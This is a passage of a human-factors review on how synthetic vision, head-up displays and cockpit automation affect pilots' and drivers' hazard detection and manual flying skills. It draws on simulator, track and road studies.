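Telling pilots to trust themselves, as a remedy for relying too much on the picture, can be fatal. The balance organs of the inner ear respond to changes in rotation, so the feeling of turning fades in a long, steady turn. When the pilot then levels the wings, the aircraft seems to bank the other way. A pilot in cloud who corrects for this feeling will steer back into the turn.

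The inner ear also confuses acceleration with tilt. If an aircraft speeds up at 2 metres per second squared, the backward push combines with gravity to make the pilot feel that the nose has risen by about 11.5 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 2/9.8. A pilot who takes off into darkness and lowers the nose to correct this may fly into the ground. Brill and colleagues attribute about a third of aviation mishaps to spatial disorientation and loss of situation awareness.

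Instructors teach pilots to believe their instruments over their bodies because the instruments are wrong far less often. Suppose a pilot in cloud feels a false bank on one flight in ten, and the attitude display fails on one flight in 10,000. When the two disagree, the feeling is about 1,000 times more likely to be wrong than the display.

Whether the display or the pilot's own eyesight is more reliable depends on the question and the conditions. If a pilot in clear air sees a mast where the synthetic view shows empty sky, the database is far more likely to be out of date than the pilot is to have imagined the mast. But on a dark night, when only the runway lights are visible, pilots tend to think they are too high and descend too low.

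Instrument training teaches pilots to compare the attitude display with the airspeed, altitude and turn indicators, and to suspect whichever one doesn't match the rest. Kunii suggests that novices follow this training closely, while experienced pilots may become overconfident in either the systems or themselves.

Hughes and Glaab tested a conflict between synthetic terrain and an altimeter. At the end of their simulator experiment, each of the 27 pilots flew with the altimeter set to the wrong pressure, so the planned flight led into or very close to a ridge. The moving map had the same wrong setting, but the synthetic terrain showed the ridge correctly. Visibility outside was about 1.6 kilometres. Eighteen pilots noticed early that something was wrong, and three noticed only when they were dangerously close. Four first noticed from the view out of the window, and two flew into the ground.

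Most pilots therefore believed a correct picture over a wrong number, which counts in favour of synthetic vision. Hughes and Glaab estimate that nearly 80% avoided an accident with the terrain picture, and that almost none would have with traditional dials. They did not test the dials, though, and four pilots were alerted by the view through the window, which suggests that some pilots with dials would also have seen the ridge in time. Some pilots said afterwards that they had thought the researchers wanted them to "stick to the numbers", so the test may have understated how many would have spoken up in a real aircraft.

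People may do worse with automation than without it when the automation is wrong and the older instruments are right. Kunii describes a NASA experiment in which airline-style crews received conflicting signs of an engine fire during take-off. An automated electronic checklist suggested shutting down engine 1, but the engine gauges showed that engine 1 was recovering and that engine 2 had the worse damage. Of the crews with the automated checklist, 75% shut down engine 1, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist. The crews with the automated checklist also discussed much less of the evidence first. A terrain picture usually does not recommend an action, as a checklist does, so a wrong picture may influence operators less.

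## What happens to drivers of ground vehicles?

A driver who doubts the AI-generated view can stop, which a pilot can't do. A driver with a clear windscreen can also compare the view with the road at any moment. But other vehicles and pedestrians are much closer to a driver than most things a pilot encounters, and the driver may have only two or three seconds to notice one. The risk depends partly on how much of the real road the driver can see, which may be none of it in a closed armoured vehicle and is nearly all of it in a family car.

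### Driving through cameras

The driver of an armoured vehicle closes the hatch under fire and then sees out only through periscopes or cameras. In the early 2000s the Dutch research organisation TNO compared the two in a real vehicle, on paved roads and rough ground. In that experiment, reported in *Driving with head-slaved camera system*, drivers wore a headset showing the view from two cameras that turned with the driver's head. They always drove best when they could look out directly. On paved roads, the headset gave them better control than periscopes on some tasks. Wide-angle lenses brought no benefit.

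A wider picture can make some parts of driving worse. A screen that fills 50 degrees of the driver's view can show 100 degrees of the outside scene only by shrinking everything to about half size. According to *Image Parameters for Driving With Indirect Viewing Systems*, also from TNO, drivers with half-size images steered less steadily and overestimated their speed. On tasks that required looking to the side, drivers did better with a 100-degree field than with a 50-degree one. The best view is therefore both wide and full-size, which requires a larger screen or several screens. The image in these experiments was live and left nothing out, so its geometry alone changed how people drove.

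Newer designs add information to the view of the terrain. *Designing an Interactive Mixed Reality Cockpit for Enhanced Soldier-Vehicle Interaction* (2023) describes a headset that surrounds soldiers with camera video and adds a dashboard about the vehicle, the mission and the crew. Its usability study compared the headset with two other interfaces. Good usability doesn't ensure that soldiers notice hazards, because a soldier could find the dashboard easy to read and still miss a ditch beside it in the video.

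Remote drivers also depend on cameras, but they can't feel the vehicle move. TNO's *Real and simulated driving with camera view* used a real car on a closed circuit to represent driving under armour, and a simulator that did not move to represent controlling an unmanned vehicle. The tasks included sharp curves, a lane change, and judging speed and distance.

A remote driver's picture also arrives late. If the video takes a quarter of a second to reach the driver, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h is already 3.5 metres beyond the place on the screen, and the driver's response takes more time to travel back. If the link fails completely, unaided skill won't help because the driver has no window to look through, so the vehicle has to be able to stop by itself.

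### Snowploughs in white-out

A snowplough operator in blowing snow faces much the same problem as a helicopter pilot in dust. Researchers at the University of Minnesota built a synthetic vision system that combines satellite positioning with a precise road map and draws the lane edges on a head-up display over the windscreen. A forward radar adds a square around obstacles that are not on the map, and the seat vibrates on one side when the truck drifts out of its lane.

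In *System Performance and Human Factors Evaluation of the Driver Assistive System (DAS)*, Rakauskas, Ward and colleagues (2003) tested the system with eight plough operators on a closed track at night. The researchers tinted the windows and dimmed the headlights to imitate a storm. Because an empty track is easier to drive than a real road, the operators also had to press buttons on a touch screen while driving. Once in each condition, an obstacle stuck out just over a metre into the lane, and the operators signalled left as soon as they saw it.

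| Condition | Distance when the operator reported the obstacle | Time left before reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear night, no display | 113 m | 7.8 s |
| Poor visibility, no display | 57 m | 4.6 s |
| Poor visibility, with display | 35 m | 2.8 s |
| Poor visibility, display with repeated signal loss | 49 m | 3.9 s |

In poor visibility, operators reported the obstacle 22 metres later with the display working normally than without the display. The difference in distance was statistically significant, but the difference in time was not. The radar detected the obstacle at 93 metres on average, and the display was supposed to show it, unlike the obstacle in the 1980 head-up display experiment.

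On packed snow, a plough travelling at 50 km/h needs roughly 70 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.2. The operator could have stopped in time by acting on the radar mark at once, but after waiting to see the obstacle could only have steered around it.

Rakauskas and colleagues suggest that operators were busy interpreting the display, or took longer to make sense of a mark on the glass than of an object on the road. Operators reported more mental effort with the display than without it, so it seems to have used up attention instead of freeing it. But the radar was inconsistent and may have been slightly misaligned. With eight operators and one obstacle per condition, the study gives reason for concern but is too small to establish how much later drivers would see a stalled car.

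It is also uncertain whether the display improves lane keeping. On one straight, operators spent 1.8% of the time outside the lane with the display and 13.2% without it, but the difference was not significant. Where they could choose their speed, they drove at about 50 km/h with or without the display. According to the report's detailed results, they corrected their steering more often with the display, but according to its summary, they did so less often.

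In a companion report, Rakauskas and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study in a simulator, in which people tended to "overdrive", or go too fast, when they had the display. The team then tested ambulance drivers and state police on a racetrack and found that adding motion cues to the display, to give a sense of speed, made them slow down. They built these cues into the snowplough version, which may be one reason the operators drove no faster with it. In another early test, plough operators used the display to drive around a track of nearly seven kilometres at reasonable speeds while curtains blocked their view ahead. The researchers thought the operators could also feel the road surface through the truck, which a remote driver can't do.

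The 2003 track test included simulated losses of the satellite signal to see what happened when the view failed. The full display alternated with a backup, with 30 seconds of the first followed by 15 seconds of the second. The backup showed only a pointer on a line, marking how far the truck was from the centre of the lane, with no view of the road ahead. Operators' speed varied more in this condition than with no display at all. Their trust in the system fell on only one of four measures. But the losses came on a regular cycle that the operators had practised, so the test shows the effect of switching between displays more than the effect of an unexpected loss. The researchers recommended a warning before the signal drops out.

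California's ploughs had similar trouble. Caltrans' *Implementation and Evaluation of the Snowplow Driver Assistance System* says the head-up display shows special symbols when the lane position is unreliable, and calls training on these symbols essential. Researchers at AHMCT, a road-maintenance research centre at the University of California, Davis, found that ice on the radar housing limited their trial. Ice would not affect lane lines drawn from a map. In weather that hides a stalled car, the operator could therefore see a neatly drawn lane with no obstacle marks, unless the system detects the fault.

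Operators like these systems. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Refining the Lane Boundary Guidance System for Snowplow Operators* (2023) reports that operators in the state felt safer and could clear a lane in one pass instead of two. The University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies' *Snowplow driver-assist system makes a tough job safer* (2023) describes a refined version that shows the truck's lane position on a screen in the cab. Saving a pass is a real gain, but feeling safer is poor evidence of how well operators detect obstacles. The operators in 2003 also rated the display useful, but they saw the obstacle later with it than without it.

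### Reading from the windscreen

Most car drivers with a head-up display can see the road well, but they may look at the display instead, or look through it without noticing what is behind it. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025), in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs*, tested this in a real car on a closed road. Twenty-four drivers followed another car at 56 km/h while reading aloud text messages shown on the windscreen. They also had to call out when they saw the leading car's brake light, a child-sized dummy at the roadside, or a small grey square in the same place.

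The 24 drivers missed or responded late to 60 of 576 events, and 21 of them did so at least once. The odds of responding in time were about three times as high without text as with one-line messages, and more than five times as high as with three-line messages. The odds did not differ significantly between message lengths. Drivers took 7.3 seconds on average to read a three-line message, during which the car travelled about 114 metres.

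Drivers were much better at detecting the dummy than the brake light, even though the brake light was straight ahead of them. This fits the view that people attend to objects rather than places. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the brake light stayed on for two seconds, while the dummy remained in view until the car passed it.

The drivers also detected objects later, at an average distance of 35 metres with three-line messages compared with 46 metres without text, a loss of about 0.7 seconds. This figure may be too high, because the researchers left out cases in which the driver saw the object before the text appeared. That removed some early detections, but only from the trials with text.

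The experiment tested text messages rather than views of the ground. It compared reading with not reading, so it can't show whether a windscreen is a worse place for messages than a dashboard. Graphics matched more closely to the scene ahead may do less harm. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two studies in which drivers were less likely to overlook hazards, such as pedestrians, that had boxes around them. They also cite one in which drivers hit the car in front more often when the display was in the middle of the windscreen. Other research found that a central display helps drivers steer, so a driver may stay in the lane better and still miss the brake lights ahead.

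Graphics that line up with the real scene can still draw people's attention away from it. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, had 30 people walk around a cluttered room with a robot dog in a simulated search and rescue. Some wore an augmented reality headset that drew their path on the floor, and others had the same information on a phone. Headset users didn't have to look at a map, but they focused on the graphics instead of the room. They knew more than phone users about where the robot was, but no more about hazards such as a remote-controlled car. These people were on foot, but a driver following an augmented reality arrow could similarly focus on the arrow instead of the surroundings.

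### When a learned model picks the hazards

In *Visionary Co-Driver*, Xiang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested an overlay that relies on learned models throughout. One model finds pedestrians and vehicles in the video, and others estimate how far away they are and whether they are on the road or the pavement. Software turns this into a written description, from which the language model GPT-3.5 predicts which pedestrians might step out. The head-up display then outlines those pedestrians in yellow.

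Thirty-six drivers sat in a mock cockpit and watched recorded street scenes. The screen went blank at chosen moments, and they answered questions about the risks they had seen. They answered correctly about pedestrians 67% of the time with a system that marked pedestrians, and 55% of the time with a basic display that showed only speed, time and directions. Their accuracy on vehicles and other objects did not change significantly, so the markings did not noticeably draw attention away from the rest of the scene. The participants averaged less than two years of driving experience and drove about 400 kilometres a year, so more experienced drivers might gain less.

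Xiang and colleagues reported one accuracy score for all pedestrians, so the result doesn't show how drivers did with those the system failed to mark. If drivers did better with marked pedestrians and worse with unmarked ones, the average could still have gone up. On a set of benchmark videos, the detector found only 57.5% of the pedestrians, though many of those it missed were far away and in little danger. The language model can't correct a miss, because the description it works from leaves that pedestrian out.

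The outline also shrinks to a small triangle once an eye tracker records that the driver has looked at it. This reduces clutter, but a driver can look at something without noticing it (inattentional blindness), and the system would then shrink the outline while the driver still needs it.

The original version took nearly 17 seconds to process two seconds of video. Xiang and colleagues estimate that newer components would cut this to 2.3 seconds. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 32 metres and a pedestrian can step off the kerb.

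*Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) proposes a way to direct drivers' attention to hazards that do not fit any of the system's labels. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and a series of marks leads them first to other places that could affect what the driver should do, then towards the hazard. This could help with a strange object on the road, but only if the software detects it.

### Changed habits and lost skills

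A reversing camera could make drivers stop looking over their shoulder. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, studied this before cameras became compulsory in new American cars in 2018. Drivers used their own vehicles for four weeks and then came back for a test drive. At the end of that drive, an unexpected obstacle appeared behind them as they reversed out of a garage bay.

In planned reversing tests, drivers spent over 25% of the time looking over their right shoulder, whether or not they had a camera. The camera therefore did not replace the shoulder check in this study. But the only people who avoided hitting the obstacle were drivers with a camera who looked at its screen more than once. An early glance at an empty screen is no help if something moves behind the car afterwards. For these drivers, checking the display too seldom was a bigger problem than relying on it too much. (Child deaths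 from reversing cars fell by 78% after the 2018 rule, according to HealthDay's *Backup cameras save kids lives study says* (2025).)

Comparing drivers with and without cameras can't show what happens when an aid disappears. Suppose a driver looks over their shoulder before nine in ten lane changes. After a year with a blind-spot light in the mirror, they look before four in ten, and they continue at that rate in a hired car without the light. Their habit has changed, but they have not lost the skill if they can still judge the gap as well as before when an instructor tells them to look. A reminder might restore the habit, but they would need practice to regain a lost skill. The ability to reverse a trailer using mirrors is more likely to decay than the ability to turn one's head, because it takes learned judgement.

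Drivers' habits seem to change with long use of other driving aids. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, cites research in which people with partially automated cars did more tasks unrelated to driving over time, both in recordings and by their own account. But these cars steer themselves, so their drivers have much less to do than drivers who use a display.

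### What carries over from the cockpit

The snowplough and text-message experiments support the cockpit finding that a head-up display can delay the detection of obstacles. The delay may matter more on the road. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard's drivers typically saw objects only two to three seconds before reaching them, so a delay as long as the pilots' 2.4 seconds in the 1980 experiment would have used up nearly all that time.

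The pooled miss rates for pilots are less useful for predicting what drivers will do, because drivers meet pedestrians and braking cars every day. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite a meta-analysis in which drivers took twice as long to detect completely unexpected events as anticipated ones. Drivers may therefore do better than pilots with common hazards and just as badly with rare ones, such as a fallen tree. The researchers had told both the plough operators and the drivers reading messages what to look for, so neither group was truly surprised.

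Drivers also have less backup and training than airline pilots. An airline captain has a second pilot who can watch the runway, and both train regularly in a simulator. A plough operator usually works alone, and a private motorist may not learn what a symbol on the display means until it first appears.

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which is too short to show whether drivers lose skills. The Minnesota team's original field trial could have come closer to showing this. Operators were to use the lane display all winter, but only in one direction along their route, with the direction changing from day to day. The researchers could then have compared the same people with and without the display on the same road, but the winter was too mild to provide enough bad visibility. To detect a loss of skill, they would also have needed to know how well each operator drove in a white-out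 before the winter began.

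## Do manual flying skills decline with reliance on automation?

Pilots offer better evidence of skill loss than drivers do, because they have used autopilots for decades and airlines regularly test them in simulators. According to the audit *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, the FAA estimates that US airline pilots use automation for 90% of their flight time, so they could easily get out of practice at flying manually.

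Flying without automation takes at least three skills. *Hand control* means moving the stick, pedals and thrust levers to hold a path and a speed. *Instrument scanning* means looking from one instrument to the next often enough to catch a drift early. The third is the thinking involved, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering what comes next, and working out which instrument is wrong when two disagree.

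To test manual flying skills, researchers switch off the autopilot and usually the flight director, a symbol on the main display that shows which way to steer. A pilot who follows the flight director still flies by hand but does not have to work out the correction. Without it, pilots fly on "raw data", the readings of height, speed, heading and position relative to the radio beams that lead to the runway.

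### Hands, eyes and thinking

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested all three skills in 16 volunteer airline pilots flying a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All had practised raw-data flying thoroughly as students, but only two still did so even occasionally, and none still practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight management computer.

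The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (the climb away from an abandoned landing). The researchers counted only large errors, where the pilot was more than 10 knots off the assigned speed or more than 300 feet (about 90 metres) off the assigned height, or where the course needle reached the end of its scale.

| Task without automation | Skill | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the course on arrival | Control and scanning | 1 of 48 |
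| Hold the assigned heights on arrival | Control and scanning | 5 of 48 |
| Stay on the glide slope, the beam that marks the descent | Control and scanning | 2 of 16 |
| Hold the assigned speeds in the missed approach | Control and scanning | 12 of 32 |
| Set the final course printed on the chart | Thinking | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point for abandoning the approach | Thinking | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | Thinking | 6 of 16 |

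Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' control of the aircraft and instrument scanning were mostly intact, but that their thinking skills had suffered more. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the navigation exercise without a large error. The others lost track of the procedure rather than forgetting how to use the equipment, since 15 of the 16 could still tune a beacon. Four pilots read a lower altitude aloud from the chart but did not descend to it.

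The difference is smaller in the full error counts than that conclusion suggests. Pilots made large errors on 34 of 336 raw-data flying tasks (10%) and 27 of 160 navigation tasks (17%), and their speed control in the missed approach was as poor as most of their navigation. The paper's table lists those speed errors under raw data, but its text attributes the higher rate to pilots with a flight director. The navigation errors could still have worse consequences, because a wrong heading in a missed approach may take the aircraft towards high ground.

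The researchers also made instruments fail after disabling the warnings that would normally identify the fault. When the pilot's altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed something odd, but only 11 visibly checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 slowed down until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

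About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them if their minds drift. But a pilot who was inattentive during the test would make errors even with every skill intact. With 16 pilots, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, notes that a companion study of mind wandering came from the same simulator sessions, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

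Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the claim that they had forgotten how to navigate is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because they once had to pass navigation tests.

### Long-haul and short-haul crews

A long-haul pilot may fly as many hours as a short-haul pilot but makes far fewer landings. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, used this difference to study the effect of practice. They tested 126 pilots from one European airline, whose roster department chose them at random. Random selection matters because pilots who doubt their own flying may be reluctant to volunteer.

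The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, so the pilots had to fly the approach by hand in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. Long-haul crews flew less accurately, and fleet was the best predictor of accuracy. Recent practice was a better predictor than total flight hours or years since flight school.

An earlier paper by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. These pilots appear to be among the same 126. The effect size *r*, where 0 means no difference between the groups, was 0.78 for sideways errors and 0.79 for height errors, both very large. The underlying test implies that a randomly chosen first officer would have flown more accurately than a randomly chosen captain about 96 times in 100. Seven captains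 and two first officers exceeded the limits for a licence test, but that difference alone is just short of statistical significance.

These two groups differed in age as well as practice. The captains were on average 20 years older and had left flight school 20 years earlier. The larger experiment partly addresses this problem by adding short-haul captains, who averaged 43 years old and 17 landings in the previous month, and long-haul first officers, who averaged 36 years old and about two landings. If age were the main cause, rank should have mattered more than fleet, but it did not.

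The aircraft is harder to rule out as a cause. All the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and all the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is over four times as heavy. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and pilots of both must meet the same limits. But Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, concede that they can't fully separate practice from aircraft type in their analysis of stick movements. Long-haul pilots moved the stick more, and more often in two directions at once, yet they strayed further from the path. Either lost skill or a less agile aircraft could explain this.

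A very large statistical effect can also correspond to a modest difference in height. The instrument shows glide-slope errors in dots of about 0.4 degrees each, and pilots must stay within one dot. Among pilots who kept correcting small errors, the typical error below 1,000 feet was 0.17 dots in the A320 and 0.31 in the A340. At 1,000 feet above the ground, those errors amount to about 7 and 13 metres of height.

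### Practice in the last month

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 pilots who all flew the Boeing 737 for one British low-fare airline, which avoided differences in aircraft type. Each pilot flew a raw-data approach with one engine shut down and a crosswind, followed by a missed approach. In the previous month, each had made between zero and ten manual approaches, averaging three.

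Pilots who had recently made more manual approaches held a steadier airspeed. After allowing for total flight hours, the correlation was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in airspeed steadiness. Total flight hours did not predict how well the pilots flew. Hours on older, less automated airliners were related to how smoothly pilots moved the controls, but not to how closely they held the path or speed.

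Ebbatson examined about 70 measures and found that 12 were significantly related to recent practice, where chance alone would have produced three or four. All 12 relationships were in the expected direction, and the one with airspeed was the strongest. However, recent practice was not significantly related to how closely pilots followed the two radio beams, the measure on which Haslbeck and Hoermann found their difference. Ebbatson's pilots had just passed their annual licence check, which probably narrowed the range of skill and made relationships harder to detect.

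A 737 pilot often chooses when to disconnect the autopilot, and a skilled pilot may choose to do so more often, so the correlation could partly reflect skill leading to practice. This is less of a problem in the Airbus experiments, where the number of landings depends mostly on the fleet and the roster. However, those experiments did not hold the aircraft constant, as Ebbatson's study did. Because the studies have different weaknesses, finding a link to recent practice in both is better evidence than either result alone.

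### Why the results seem to conflict

Casner and colleagues found hand control mostly intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann found that it declines. Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. By the Airbus measure, a pilot whose glide-slope error grows from 0.17 to 0.31 dots has become much less accurate. The 747 measure counted an error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, so it would record no error for the same pilot. In the 2014 paper, 20 of the 27 long-haul captains also stayed within licence limits. Pilots can therefore become less precise without often becoming unsafe, at least in a simulator with an otherwise working aircraft.

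The studies also made different comparisons. Casner and colleagues had no group of well-practised pilots, so they could not have detected the gap that the Airbus experiments measured. The Airbus experiments tested an approach on radio beams, not navigating by chart or diagnosing faulty instruments, so they neither support nor contradict the finding that thinking skills fade more.

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) is harder to reconcile with the other studies. Thirty US airline pilots flew five manoeuvres on raw data (basic instrument readings without automated guidance), and an examiner graded them from 1 to 5, with 4 as the standard for an airline licence. The average grade for every manoeuvre was below that standard, ranging from under 2.4 for holding (circling in a set pattern) to 3.2 for take-off. The 12 pilots of large, mostly long-haul aircraft did no worse than the 18 pilots of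 smaller aircraft, even though the pilots of smaller aircraft made many more landings.

With groups of this size, only a difference of at least about one standard deviation would be reliably detectable, and a five-point grade is too coarse to show small differences in accuracy. Frequent landings may also not help with raw-data flying if the flight director is on each time. Most of Gillen's pilots said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but the survey did not establish whether they did so on raw data.

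### How fast unused skills fade

Research outside aviation also finds that physical skills fade less than cognitive ones. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. Performance barely changed immediately after training (an effect size of −0.01), but after more than a year it had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. A person who was average at the end of training would then perform at about the 8th percentile of the original group.

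Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people rehearsed the task mentally, so their result describes only unrehearsed thinking skills. One might expect rehearsal to help preserve these skills. A pilot who works out each next step while the computer navigates is rehearsing them, unlike one who just lets it run. This fits Casner and colleagues' explanation for their 747 results.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger analysis, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, or about one standard deviation in a year, and speed fell by 0.06 a month. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. The analysis does not retest the split between physical and thinking skills, because it covers only skills with a physical component. Reciting the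 steps of a procedure would not count, as Tatel (2023) explains in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation the analysis appears to be based on.

These rates probably overstate skill loss in airline pilots. In the 1998 analysis, 88% of the results came from laboratories, and participants had often only recently learned the task. Airline pilots have practised for thousands of hours beyond basic competence, and according to earlier reviews cited by Arthur and colleagues, such overlearning is the most important protection against decay. Pilots also seldom stop flying by hand completely. The analyses are more useful for showing which skills to worry about than for predicting when a given pilot will need retraining.

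### What pilots and airlines report

Surveys give a wider view, but they measure opinions and policies, not skill. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% of pilots thought that flying an automated aircraft had worn down their manual skills. In Gillen's, 79% agreed at least somewhat that their basic instrument skills had declined. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* reports that in a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, only 36% of pilots said their airline supported manual flying without restrictions.

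In a more recent international survey, the firm International Development of Technology questioned managers instead of pilots. The respondents were heads of training, training managers and chief pilots. The firm's president, Sunjoo Advani, presented the results at a 2025 training conference. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) gives the number of airlines as both 22 and 23. About 30% of respondents admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand. All the European airlines said they did know, though Advani questioned some of their answers. Respondents also commented that pilots avoid manual flying because the airline's flight-data monitoring might flag their deviations.

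With so few airlines, one answer changes a percentage by more than four points, and managers who took part may care more about the subject than those who did not. Halldale also describes an analysis of flight data from one airline outside Europe, in which 25 to 30% of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This analysis is based on behaviour rather than opinion. It shows imperfect technique, but it cannot show a decline without older records from the same airline.

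In 2019 Canada, Peru, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States submitted a paper on pilots' dependence on automation to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, as ATW's *US-led group urges ICAO to study cockpit automation dependence* reports. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that an ICAO working group has since concluded that many pilots rely too much on automated systems and lack fundamental hand-flying skills. They write that the group blames too little training and guidance to accompany new cockpit technology. The conclusion shows that the concern is international, but the simulator experiments are better evidence of how much skill pilots have lost.

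Pilots can report fairly reliably whether their airline allows manual flying and roughly how often they do it, but they are less reliable judges of their own skill. All the pilots in Gillen's study agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data. Their average grades were below the licence standard on every manoeuvre, and their self-ratings did not match their grades. Pilots who believe their skills have declined may therefore be right but underestimate the decline.

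### Following the same pilots

None of the airline studies measured the same pilots before and after years of automated flying. They compared pilots with different amounts of recent manual practice, and inferred that the less practised ones used to be better. A long-haul captain with an error of 0.31 dots may have had an error of 0.17 dots ten years ago, or may never have been that accurate.

In an older experiment, which Casner and colleagues take as their starting point, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand control held up well, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly. However, these pilots did no flying during the gap, whereas an airline pilot would spend those months watching a machine perform the same procedures.

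Pilots who change fleets would be good subjects for a test of skill loss. An airline could measure how well a group flew on raw data before they moved from short-haul to long-haul flying, and again a year later in the same simulator. Testing colleagues who stayed on short-haul routes at the same times would show how much of any change came from repeating the test. The pilots in the 2014 Airbus paper already had four simulator sessions a year, so the extra cost might be small.

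Some experiments test the same pilots with different amounts of automation, but only within a short period. *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, by Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues, describes one by a Toulouse team, including Mickaël Causse, that tracked the eyes of professional airline pilots in a full flight simulator. With more automation, the pilots flew more accurately and had a lower workload, but spent less time looking at important flight readings. This shows how automation affects scanning while it is on, but not whether pilots who look less at their instruments on every flight eventually scan worse without automation.

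### Displays that leave the pilot in control

The evidence on autopilots applies only partly to synthetic views, because a synthetic view does not move the controls. A pilot who flies by hand while using one still practises hand control, so the results from long-haul crews are no reason to expect that skill to fade.

The flight director is a closer comparison, especially for a highway-in-the-sky display. Both compute the path and leave the pilot to fly it by hand. Behrend and Lafargue (2019) note that pilots fly most approaches with the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think that following its commands by hand is probably not enough to maintain instrument scanning skills, because the pilot can follow one symbol without reading the underlying instruments. A tunnel drawn over terrain could have the same effect.

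Ebbatson describes an accident in which a crew lost this kind of guidance. The pilots of an Airbus A321 approaching East Midlands airport disconnected the autopilot in fairly good weather and followed the flight director. They had not selected the approach mode, so the symbol never prompted them to descend, and the aircraft ended up too high. They then switched the flight director off and continued on raw data. The pilot could not steady the approach, the speed fell too far, and the tail struck the runway. The pilot had been flying by hand before the guidance went, but with the path already worked out. (One accident can't show whether this pilot had lost the skill or never had enough of it.)

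The result on thinking skills is the most relevant to a terrain picture without a drawn path. The 747 pilots normally had a map that showed the aircraft on its route, and several lost track of where they were without it. They had flown by hand for part of many flights, but they had relied on the map to picture their position. A synthetic view similarly spares pilots from having to picture the ground ahead. It automates less of the task than the flight management computer, which also selects each next step, so any loss of skill may be smaller.

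## Does the skill of reading terrain unaided decline?

Reading terrain involves more than picturing the ground ahead. Pilots and drivers who work by eye also judge height from how large familiar objects such as trees appear and how fast the ground's texture moves past. Smooth snow and still water give few such clues. They judge slope, because a helicopter that lands on too steep a hillside can roll over. They recognise landmarks and match the map to the ground, for example by working out which of three similar valleys has the bend shown by the contour lines. They also search for obstacles. A wire is often invisible against a hillside, so pilots look for the poles supporting it.

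Another part of the skill is judging *closure speed*, or how fast the gap to an object is shrinking, which people do without conscious calculation. If a helicopter is 100 metres from a boulder and closing at 20 metres a second, it will reach the boulder in five seconds, and the boulder's image is growing by about a fifth each second. The time to contact is roughly the size of the image divided by its rate of growth, so people can judge it by eye without knowing the distance or the speed. In 1976 the psychologist David Lee proposed that drivers use this information to control their braking. If the time to contact shrinks by less than half a second every second, braking steadily at the present rate will stop the vehicle in time.

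Displays can take over these tasks separately. Terrain colours show height, a moving map does the matching, and a detector's cues do some of the searching. One ability could therefore decline while the others do not.

Nobody appears to have published a study that followed pilots or drivers through months or years of using a synthetic or augmented view and then tested how well they read terrain without it. Existing studies involve beginners, other tasks or other kinds of aid.

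### Landing lessons with drawn guidance

The closest experiments are on landing training. In *Simulator Scene Detail and Visual Augmentation Guidance in Landing Training*, Taylor, Lintern and colleagues (1991) taught beginning flight students to land in a simulator, varying the detail in the picture, the number of practice landings, and whether the display added visual guidance. Students who had trained with the guidance did better in a later simulator test, as did those who had trained with a moderately detailed scene instead of a plain one.

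In a real aircraft, the result for detail was reversed. Students who had trained with the plain scene did better than those who had practised landings with the more detailed one, and so did students who had spent the same simulator time practising a pattern on instruments.

Lintern, Taylor and Koonce (1997) reported that guidance helped students land the aircraft if they had trained with a plain scene, but made them worse at landing if they had trained with a moderately detailed one. Perhaps guidance teaches students which features to watch when the scene is plain, but they follow only the guidance when the scene is busier, though this is a guess. If it is right, training with guidance on a detailed AI-generated view would be a poor way to learn.

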